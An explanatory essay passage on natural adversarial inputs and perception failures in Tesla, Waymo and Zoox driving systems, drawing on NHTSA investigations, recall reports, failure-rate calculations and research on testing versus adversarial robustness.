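The experiment offers a possible but unproven explanation of the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had Tesla's camera but not its detector, and they could not obtain recordings of the crashes. They also point out that their results can't explain why a car's radar failed to detect a parked vehicle. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. Tesla replied that its reward programme for reported security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. An attacker could use such lights on purpose, but police and ambulance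 crews also use them every day in their normal work.

### Glare, dust and smoke

Flare from emergency lights degrades part of a camera image. Low sun or thick dust can degrade nearly all of it, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD detects when this happens. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

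NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

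The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents. This is a stage of the investigation, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. It suspects it doesn't know of every crash, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

The investigation concerns two errors that can occur together. The software may miss a vehicle, and it may fail to detect that its view is too poor to rely on. The second error resembles the misplaced confidence that ImageNet-O tests for. A system that detected the poor view could still hand control back to the driver.

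These scenes are natural adversarial inputs if a person could pick out the vehicle in the recorded frames, because the software then misread a readable picture. If glare had erased the vehicle from the frames, no software could have found it, and the weakness lies in the sensors. A driver who lowers the sun visor might see the vehicle in either case. NHTSA has not published the recordings, so the documents establish that visibility was poor and vehicles were missed, but not whether the vehicles were visible in the frames.

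Tesla and the agency also differ on how far updates have solved the problem. Tesla concluded that a newer version of the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025, it said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked for the tests behind this technique and a list of the cars that use it. The agency also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras.

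Smoke led to a recall the same month at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had not been marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no other event of this kind, according to its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The company recalled all 105 of its vehicles and updated their software by 15 July.

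The smoke hid the fire scene from the car, as it would have from a person. But the smoke itself was plainly visible, and most drivers would have seen it as a reason to stop. Zoox said that its software "may not detect and respond to" heavy smoke, which leaves open whether the car failed to recognize the smoke or recognized it and drove on. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the top US car-safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. That pattern describes the vehicles' behavior, which may have several causes.

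### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then set off again too early. The cars had therefore detected the buses.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in a bus's way and moved on to clear the road. The error concerned what the bus would do, not what was in the picture, so by the definition that Salay and colleagues use for camera frames, it was a bad decision and not a misperception.

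Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, reported no collisions, and finished updating its 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted another violation on 1 December. Either the update had not fully removed the fault, or some cars were passing buses for another reason.

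A May 2026 recall over flooded roads is a simpler example of a bad decision after correct detection. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane too flooded to drive through and slow down, but not stop.

Closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. Waymo says that in six of these cases, near Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs and drove past them. By that description, the cars misperceived signs meant to be easy for drivers to read, but Waymo published no images of the signs.

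In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes these entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. A car that failed to recognize the closure misread the scene, but a car could also have registered the cones and made a bad decision to drive between them to avoid something it rated as more dangerous. Waymo's software update addressed both possibilities, so it doesn't show which one was responsible.

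The problem continued after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It suspended freeway driving and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

One car also tried to overtake police who were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, and briefly used the shoulder to do so. It had probably detected the police cars as vehicles, since it was steering around them, but it treated a deliberate roadblock as slow traffic. An object detector could correctly box every object in that scene without indicating that the police cars were blocking the road on purpose.

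The other November recall covers cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them with hand signals. A car that stops and then moves may have recognized the officer and misread the next gesture, or read the gestures correctly and given them too little weight. Waymo had no remedy by the end of the month.

### What a log would have to show

NHTSA's July letter to Tesla indicates what evidence is needed to tell these failures apart. NHTSA asked for the original video from each crash, a version with the software's annotations, a reconstruction of the driver's display, and a drawing of the car's planned path among other road users. It also asked when the system had given alerts and which software version the car was running.

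An investigator could start with the original video and ask whether a person can identify the hazard in it early enough to react. They could then compare the video with the objects the software detected at the same moments, including their class and position. If these detections are correct, the fault must lie in how the software predicted the objects' movements or planned its path.

| Can a person identify the hazard in the recording? | Did the software register it correctly? | Type of failure |
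|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Misperception |
| No | No | Degraded sensing |
| Yes | Yes | Bad decision |

The log has to cover more than a single frame. In the Tempe crash, the software labeled the object "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact and "unknown" about a second later, and this switching was part of the failure. The log also has to include detections that the software rejected. If a detector finds a car with a confidence of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4, the software rejects the car, and a log of only accepted objects would look the same as if the detector had found nothing. An engineer who knew the score could consider a lower threshold, whereas a complete miss would call for a different detector or better training data.

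One failure can also fall under more than one heading, as in Tempe, where changing labels and a built-in delay both contributed. A system can misread a scene and still drive correctly, as the Tesla in the moon video did if it really held its speed.

For many recent incidents, no such log is public. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) relates a driver's account of almost hitting a train because FSD version 14.3.7 did not brake for an active railroad crossing. A separate NHTSA investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's software, mostly at intersections, also covers railroad crossings. The software may have missed the warning signal, failed to detect the train or made a planning error, and the driver's account isn't enough to determine which.

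## How often does this happen in the field?

Nobody publishes how often deployed systems misread scenes that people find easy. The available data cover crashes, complaints or failed tests, which leave out most misperceptions and include many events with other causes. The best-documented case is unexpected braking in Teslas. Reports of it fell from about 11 per 10,000 cars per year in 2021–22 to about 0.3 in 2025, but no one outside Tesla can tell how many of these incidents began with a misperception.

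### Why there is no rate per mile

Calculating a rate per mile requires counting misperceptions, which a car can't do itself. Software that mistakes the moon for a traffic light records a traffic light. To find the error, someone has to compare the recording with what was there, then judge whether a person would have read the scene easily. The camera in the emergency-light experiments recorded 36 frames a second, or about 130,000 an hour. A company could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of its recordings, but no manufacturer has published such an estimate.

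The company would also have to choose what to count. If a detector misses a parked lorry for two seconds at that frame rate, the miss could count as one error or as 72, one for each frame. Since many wrong frames are harmless, Salay and colleagues count patterns of errors instead. One example is a drive in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. The rate of such a pattern is a better measure of danger than the share of wrong frames.

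In the United States, manufacturers must report a crash to NHTSA if driver assistance was on within about 30 seconds of the impact and the crash was serious enough, for example if an airbag deployed or someone was hurt. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counts 3,763 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla blacked out the description of events in 99.9% of them, along with the software version, so readers can't tell misperceptions from other causes, or even Autopilot from FSD. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions.

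### Unexpected braking in Teslas

In February 2022 NHTSA began to investigate what owners called "phantom braking", in which a car suddenly slows on an apparently clear road. The investigation covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD switched on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the opening document, lists 354 complaints over nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 cars, and new reports had almost stopped, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026):

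| Period | Reports | Cars | Reports per 10,000 cars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to 16 February 2022 | 354 | 416,000 | 11.3 |
| 2024 | 45 | 695,000 | 0.65 |
| 2025 | 19 | 695,000 | 0.27 |
| 1 January to 29 June 2026 | 3 | 695,000 | 0.09 |

The first rate is 354 / 416,000 × 12/9, or about 11.3 complaints per 10,000 cars per year. By 2025, the rate had fallen by about 98%. The early figure is approximate. Tesla was still selling these cars, so the average number on the road was below 416,000 and the true rate was higher. However, the closing document gives 314 complaints for the same date, which would lower the rate to 10.1. Neither correction changes the size of the decline much.

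Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, but complaints did not drop immediately. On 4 May, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla that it had received 758 reports, so 404 had arrived in the 11 weeks since the investigation opened. Some owners were probably reporting earlier incidents after hearing about the investigation. NHTSA noted that complaints had clustered around a recall, the opening of the case and press coverage. Part of the later decline may come from owners no longer bothering to report a familiar problem. The updates probably helped, but we can't tell from the complaint counts by how much.

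Complaints are also a poor measure of how often braking events occur. By the end, NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla had received 25,731, about 22 times as many, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. The number of braking events may be far higher, because owners described braking that often recurred within a single drive, and many drivers never complain. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicles. If that figure covers all the reports, they came from about one car in 200, with an average of seven reports per car.

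Some false stops are not misperceptions. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which is consistent with software mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. But a car could also slow because its map has the wrong speed limit, or because it wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in. NHTSA gives no breakdown by cause, but it found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. The link is plausible because a camera-only car can't check a doubtful shadow against radar, but the timing alone doesn't show which stops radar would have prevented.

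NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Two later deaths show how hard such events are to classify. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3 cars that stood still in live freeway lanes in October 2025, with driver assistance engaged, until other vehicles hit them. Both were 2020 cars, which the investigation did not cover, and the complaints NHTSA examined had involved brief slowing, not complete stops.

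Tesla blacked out its account of both crashes. A misperception could have stopped the cars, but so could a safety feature. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators, FSD brings the car to a controlled stop if an inattentive driver ignores repeated warnings. If the cars in these crashes had a similar feature switched on, they may have stopped because the driver ignored warnings.

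### Known cases per vehicle

NHTSA's other Tesla investigations also state how many vehicles they cover, so it is possible to compare the number of known cases per vehicle:

| Subject of the investigation | Vehicles | Known cases | Cases per million vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | 25,900 reports | about 37,300 |
| Incidents while a car drives itself through a car park | 2,585,000 | 159 incidents | 62 |
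| Traffic violations with FSD | 2,880,000 | more than 50 reports | more than 17 |
| FSD crashes in reduced visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes | 2.8 |

The figures in the third row come from Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The investigations cover different periods, but the rows differ so much mostly because people counted different things. An owner can file a complaint about braking in a few minutes, while a crash in poor visibility requires a vehicle in the way, software that fails to respond to it and a driver who doesn't step in.

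The low-visibility figure also depends on which vehicles are in the denominator. In the first stage of the case, NHTSA counted 2.41 million vehicles, which gives 3.7 crashes per million. When it upgraded the case in March 2026, NHTSA (2026) added newer cars, and the rate fell to 2.8 although the number of crashes didn't change. A more useful denominator would be the miles FSD has driven in glare, dust or fog, but Tesla says it can't currently break down its fleet data by weather or lighting.

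The crash count may also be too low, as NHTSA suspects. Tesla took until late June 2024 to report one fatal crash that happened in November 2023.

The closest figure to a rate per use comes from Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a Tesla across a car park with a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports that "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions led to an incident. If "millions" means at least two million, the 159 known incidents amount to at most 8 per 100,000 sessions. Most impacts involved parking gates, parked cars and short bollards, which people recognize easily.

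That rate still includes incidents other than misperceptions. In almost all the incidents, either the system or the person with the phone failed to fully detect the surroundings or to respond properly. In two crashes, snow covered the front cameras, which is degraded sensing. In another incident, a car didn't yield to the arm of a garage gate, and Tesla responded by improving the network that detects occupied space. That fix suggests a misperception but doesn't prove one.

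### Collision rates

Tesla publishes collision rates, although outsiders can't audit the mileage used to calculate them. The table gives its figures for North America from January to October 2025, in collisions per million miles. "Manual" refers to Teslas that people drove themselves, with automatic emergency braking and similar features available.

| Type of road | FSD, major | Manual, major | FSD, minor | Manual, minor |
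|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Arterial | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| Urban collector | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 2.14 |
| Local access | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 2.78 |

These rates describe the software and a supervising driver together. If FSD fails to detect a cyclist and the driver brakes in time, the error doesn't appear in the table. The comparison with manual driving is also uncertain, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, time of day or traffic density. The rate of major collisions with FSD is about five times as high on local roads as on highways, so a single overall rate would depend heavily on where people use the system.

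Waymo's robotaxis have no supervising driver, so their crash record is a better guide to the system itself. In the company's own comparisons, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about safety but weak evidence about perception, because a cautious car can misread a scene and still hurt no one. Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026, so these incidents would not have changed its injury rate even if the cars had misread the cones.

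Tesla's tests in six European cities come closer to measuring a failure rate per encounter. Engineers tested FSD on fixed routes and scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crossings. The cars passed 99.7% of the tests at pedestrian crossings, 99.2% at intersections and 98.9% at roundabouts, where they failed about 77 of 6,974 tests. But these tests measure driving as a whole, so a car can fail one by hesitating or choosing a poor lane even when it detects everything correctly.

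### Which errors become public

Striking errors get more attention than their frequency warrants. A video of a car slowing for the moon spreads easily, but people seldom post the uneventful drives that would show how rare the mistake is. Complaints about unexpected braking also rose with publicity. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of 2021 and got another 215 in the next seven weeks.

Harmless errors usually go unrecorded. If a car fails to detect a van in the next lane for half a second, probably nobody will notice. A driver who brakes early may never learn whether the software had missed the hazard or was about to brake too.

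People can also fail to recognize a serious crash as a failure of driver assistance. Electrek has matched several apparently ordinary crashes to Tesla filings that show driver assistance was engaged. In one, a car left a Texas road at 104 mph, and police had suspected a medical episode. The car's software may have read the road correctly, but no one could have counted the crash before Electrek made the match. Senator Markey's office warns that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla the data, so automatic reporting may miss some of the worst cases. Counts for recent months are also incomplete. A new release of NHTSA's data raised Tesla's count for May 2026 by 139 crashes, to 207, according to Electrek.

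Publicity skews the mix of known errors towards vivid ones, while missing reports lower the total by an unknown factor, so these biases don't cancel out. In the braking case, Tesla received 22 complaints for each one that reached the regulator. Drivers feel a sudden stop, so this gap is probably wider for errors that nobody notices.

### From a small rate to many events

A rare error can be invisible to one driver and routine for a manufacturer. If a system misreads each encounter with probability p, and encounters are independent, the probability of at least one error in N encounters is

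1 − (1 − p)^N

The average number of errors is Np. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every car meets 20 traffic lights a day and its software misreads one in 10 million:

| Invented example | Encounters in a year | Average number of errors | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 7,300 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 cars | 7.3 million | 0.73 | 52% |
| 100,000 cars | 730 million | 73 | almost 100% |

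The owner of one car would wait about 1,400 years on average to see this error, while the manufacturer would have one every five days across its fleet. Videos of the error can therefore keep appearing even if the rate is very low, and a driver can go years without seeing an error that happens somewhere in the fleet every week.

The average of 73 holds even if the errors are not independent, but the probabilities require independence. One Tesla owner's car repeatedly stopped for the same billboard. If errors cluster like this, the 73 could come from a few cars that pass the same few objects every day, and most of the fleet would have none. An engineer would want to know whether errors cluster, because a few bad locations are much easier to fix than 73 unrelated mistakes.

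### Why one wrong frame rarely causes a crash

A car processes many frames of the same object, and a misperception usually has to last before it affects the driving. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, model the step from perception errors to collisions:

λ = Σ λₚ × pₛ

Here λ is the rate of collisions and λₚ is the rate of one type of perception error, such as a missed vehicle or a false alarm. The term pₛ is the probability that the car is in a situation where that error would cause a collision, and the sum runs over the types of error. For example, failing to detect the vehicle ahead does no harm if that vehicle is pulling away.

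Cars on German highways spend an estimated 19.9% of their time in situations where missing a vehicle ahead would be dangerous, based on drone recordings. Human drivers there go roughly 100,000 hours between severe accidents. To match them, an automated car could have only one severe miss in about 20,000 hours of those situations.

A lidar-based detector made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in all, in 1.4 hours of recordings at five frames a second. If each frame counts as an error, the rate is 12.1 errors an hour, and the model predicts a severe collision after about 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error raises the predicted time to about 2.3 hours.

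Oboril and colleagues used a research detector that finds about 90% of objects, and they assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle is standing still and the car is travelling at the speed limit, so neither figure describes a real robotaxi. But the sixfold difference between the figures shows how much the result depends on whether frames or events are counted.

In the same data, errors cluster strongly in neighbouring frames. The detector failed severely in 17 of 25,200 frames, or 0.07%. If those failures had occurred at random, two in a row would be expected about once in 87 such recordings. Instead, they came in runs averaging nearly six frames, or just over a second. Whatever causes a detector to fail in one frame, such as an unusual shape or a distracting background, is usually still there in the next.

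A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection by treating a recently detected object as still present. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row, and the detector misses 1% of frames. If misses were independent, the probability of missing all five frames in a given run would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%. Tracking therefore removes most brief errors but leaves persistent ones, including many caused by natural adversarial inputs.

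A second type of sensor can help with persistent errors, but the benefit depends on how the car combines the two. For example, a camera and a radar might each miss 1% of obstacles and raise a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle would then miss only 0.01% of obstacles but brake falsely on about 2% of clear stretches. A car that brakes only when both report one would miss about 2% of obstacles but brake falsely on only 0.01% of clear stretches. The gains are smaller in practice because real sensors share some weaknesses. Thick smoke, for instance, can block a camera and lidar together.

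False alarms are usually less dangerous than misses. Oboril and colleagues calculated that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h would cause a severe collision only if another car was following within 20 metres. This helps explain why NHTSA identified no collisions in more than 25,000 reports of unexpected braking from Tesla owners.

### How many miles would show that a failure is rare?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive without a failure to show that failures are rare. If the true rate is r failures per mile, the probability of none in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence, that probability must fall to 5%:

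n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The company would probably update the software during that time, so the miles wouldn't all come from a single version.

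The formula also shows that a short record without collisions is weak evidence of safety. Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles of FSD testing in Europe without a collision caused by the system. That rules out only rates above about 3.8 collisions per million miles, and every FSD rate in Tesla's North American data is already below that. A system that caused one collision per million miles would have had a 45% chance of the same record.

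Applying this method to misperceptions would mean checking recordings, because a misperception can go unnoticed. If reviewers checked three million randomly chosen frames and found no serious error, they could rule out rates above one per million frames. Three million frames is about 23 hours of video at 36 frames a second, but the frames would have to come from many different drives because neighbouring frames are so alike. Even a rate of one per million would mean a frame with a serious error roughly every eight hours of driving.

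## Do such inputs matter if nobody is searching for them?

Natural adversarial inputs matter even if nobody searches for them, because a system that handles enough ordinary inputs will encounter some by chance. How much they matter depends on how often they occur and how much harm each failure does. Ordinary testing measures frequent failures well, but it can miss a rare scene where failure has severe consequences.

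### An attacker who changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues describe a very simple attack, which they call the test set attack. The attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered input and hopes the model gets it wrong. If the model gets it right, the attacker can keep submitting others until the model gets one wrong.

If the model fails on a share p of such inputs and the tries are independent, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average to find a failure. The strong ImageNet classifier that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed made major mistakes on about 0.8% of images, so an attacker would need about 125 pictures to find one. The chance of finding at least one passes 50% after 87 pictures and reaches 95% after 373.

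People can find inputs that fool a classifier without knowing anything about machine learning. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, and it is reasonably accurate on ordinary photographs. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter and found many pictures that users had fooled it with. Some were staged, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but others simply showed a granola bar or a traffic cone.

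An attacker who needs one particular error has a harder task, because p is then the rate of that error alone. The system's owner can also limit the number of tries. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture. With p at 0.8%, a single try succeeds less than 1% of the time. But the attacker could search in private with a similar model and submit only a picture that fooled it. This works to the extent that failures transfer between models, and many of the failures in ImageNet-A do.

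### A fleet makes the same draws

A fleet of cars encounters so many ordinary scenes that it can come across inputs that cause errors even when nobody is searching for them. With enough cars, even a very rare error happens regularly somewhere in the fleet. The cars also run the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one car is likely to cause it in others.

Suppose 1,000 drivers pass the same odd scene, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of misreading it. On average one driver will misread it, and more than a few errors would be very unlikely. Now suppose 1,000 identical cars pass it, and their software misreads one odd scene in 1,000. The average is still one error per scene, but usually no car fails, and occasionally all of them do. Sharing a model concentrates failures in a few scenes without by itself raising their average number. Real cars would not all fail on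 exactly the same scenes, because each sees a scene from a slightly different position and in different light.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed backwards and at an angle so that it stuck out into the next lane. After the first collision the tow truck drove on, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*, 2024). Waymo said its cars "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" (Tech Brew, 2024). This was an error in prediction rather than perception, but a shared perception error could repeat in the same way.

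Shared software also makes repairs easier. Waymo updated the whole fleet after the crashes, whereas nobody can correct a thousand human drivers at once.

### The case for relying on ordinary testing

The main objection is that when nobody is searching for failures, they turn up only as often as they naturally occur, and engineers already measure how often that is. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the error rate on a test set is the best unbiased estimate of the error rate on the kind of data it was drawn from. Once a system is in use, its owner can also learn about failures from field reports and send out updates. On this view, natural adversarial inputs are ordinary errors that look strange, and they need no separate research.

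Preparing for an attacker who never comes can even make a system worse. Suppose that a defence gains G points of accuracy on attacked inputs and loses L points on ordinary ones. If a is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the defence raises overall accuracy only if

a × G > (1 − a) × L, or a > L / (L + G)

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs. Another defended model was not the best choice at any share of attacks. If nobody attacks, any accuracy the defense loses on ordinary inputs is lost for no benefit. A model with that lower accuracy would also be more vulnerable to the test set attack.

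The second part of the objection is that natural failures reveal little about a model's worst-case behavior. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on crafted examples, suggested that such examples are extremely unlikely to occur naturally yet lie close to almost every ordinary image. It compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line even though a randomly chosen point is almost never rational.

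Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they considered every possible image that a network assigns to it with confidence above 0.9. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, while natural photographs of a class vary in only about 20. The "cat" set extends in so many dimensions that any picture of a lorry is close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat.

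That network classified 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reveal this weakness. Gilmer and colleagues cite an even wider gap on an artificial dataset, where fewer than one random input in 100 million produced an error but an attacker could reliably find errors.

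Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, disagreed with the others' argument that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space. He replied that volume is usually irrelevant. In his view, the frequency of errors matters when there is no attacker, while an attacker needs errors that are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. This supports the objection for crafted noise, which almost never arises by chance in ordinary video, but not for natural failures, which do arise by chance.

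### Rare scenes and scenes missing from every test

The calculation with G and L treats every error as equally serious, which is reasonable for photo albums but not for cars. A failure that occurs once in a billion encounters barely changes the error rate, but it may kill someone. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing such a failure. They recommend testing with an adversary even when nobody expects an attack, because if a powerful adversary can't make the system fail, unforeseen randomness is unlikely to cause a failure either.

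The best reason to study worst cases without an attacker in mind is that a system that withstands them should also withstand inputs that arise by chance. But this holds only if the adversary is allowed to make the kinds of changes that occur naturally. Testing against faint noise does not cover a pickup truck being towed backwards. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that resisting small changes to pixels does not imply robustness under more realistic conditions. Adversarial training does little to prevent most natural failures, which is consistent with that.

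Some scenes are also missing from the test data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses stop signs as an example. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on a panel of lights. Drivers should ignore one that is printed on a shirt, mounted on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. If a variant appears in one picture per million, a test set of 50,000 random pictures has a 95% chance of containing none. The measured error rate is still unbiased, but a test set without the variant can't measure performance on it.

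*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues that collecting more data had not solved this problem for driving, and that companies have little incentive to prepare for events they have never experienced. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why more data may help so little. In their simplified model, only a share ρ of driving events contains useful information about safety, and the rest adds random noise to the signal a network learns from. Leaving out the uninformative events would reduce the variance of that signal by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million if one event in a million is informative.

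Updates don't always work either. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had finished updating its cars to stop them passing school buses. The Machine Record, an online registry, reports that NHTSA began examining the update on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was finished. Waymo's cars had detected the buses, so the fault was in how they decided to act, but the case shows that a known fault can persist after an official fix. An update prompted by field reports also comes too late to prevent the first crash.

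Defenders of ordinary testing can answer that a safe car doesn't need a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues note that stop signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions are missing signs. A car must handle those cases safely, and the same caution would protect it when it fails to recognize a sign that is there. This answer is strong for missed signs but weaker for an object that the car has no other reason to expect, such as a trailer across a motorway.

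Testers can also sometimes forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with text. Instead of waiting for a harmful answer, they measured how likely each test question was to produce one, and extrapolated from the riskiest questions. Using 900 questions, they predicted the highest risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. If question i has probability pᵢ of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

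1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the fleet calculation with a different risk for each encounter. A car company might try something similar with near misses. But Jones and colleagues assumed that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, so their method can't account for an entirely new kind of scene.

Liu and Feng propose training on the rare, informative events, including near misses as well as crashes. Engineers first have to find those events among millions of uneventful ones, so defenders of ordinary testing need a search too.

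### Filtering as a search

Filtering is a search of this kind. ImageNet-A and Natural Adversarial Objects were built by people who, unlike a car company, wanted failures, and who searched through real pictures instead of crafting noise. In effect, they carried out the test set attack on a large scale and kept the results instead of stopping at the first success.

Natural Adversarial Objects shows how little human effort it can take to find such inputs. People checking the pictures at random would have had to look at about 240 for each failure that Lau and colleagues confirmed. The pictures already had labels, so a program could discard most of them, leaving people only about 5.5 to check per confirmed failure. Lau and colleagues warn that attackers could also use such pictures, without access to the model's internal parameters.

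But failures that are easy to find with a search aren't necessarily common. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) separates finding a failure from estimating how often failures happen. It tests programs that drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body upright. To guide the search, the researchers trained a network to predict which starting conditions were risky, using failures from earlier and weaker versions of each program. For a typical version of the program controlling the body, random testing needed about 110,000 runs to find a fall, and the guided search needed 33. The guided search result can't be used as an estimate of how often the program fell, which was about once in 110,000 ordinary runs.

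A search can still yield a failure rate if the searchers record how they chose each case. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting case x in ordinary use and q(x) the probability that the search picks it. The estimate from n cases is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × c(xᵢ)

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the search picks a kind of scene 100 times as often as it occurs, each failure there counts for one hundredth.

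ImageNet-A can't be corrected this way. Graduate students chose the final pictures by eye, and nobody knows how likely they were to pick any given one. The formula also fails wherever q is zero but failures are possible. Lau and colleagues never looked for missed objects, so reweighting their pictures can't show how often a detector misses something. The finished collections show that failures exist and that a modest effort can find thousands.

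### When an accidental weakness becomes known

A search can also change how often a failure occurs, because other people may use the results. Feldman and colleagues describe two ways flashing emergency lights could cause a crash. A distracted driver relying on driver assistance at night could approach a parked police car. An attacker could also set up such lights at a random place to disrupt any passing car, or switch them on when a particular car comes near. The researchers bought the lights for their experiment online.

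They compare this to Rowhammer, a fault in computer memory in which repeatedly reading one row of cells can corrupt data in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer began as a reliability problem, and attackers later used it to break into computers.

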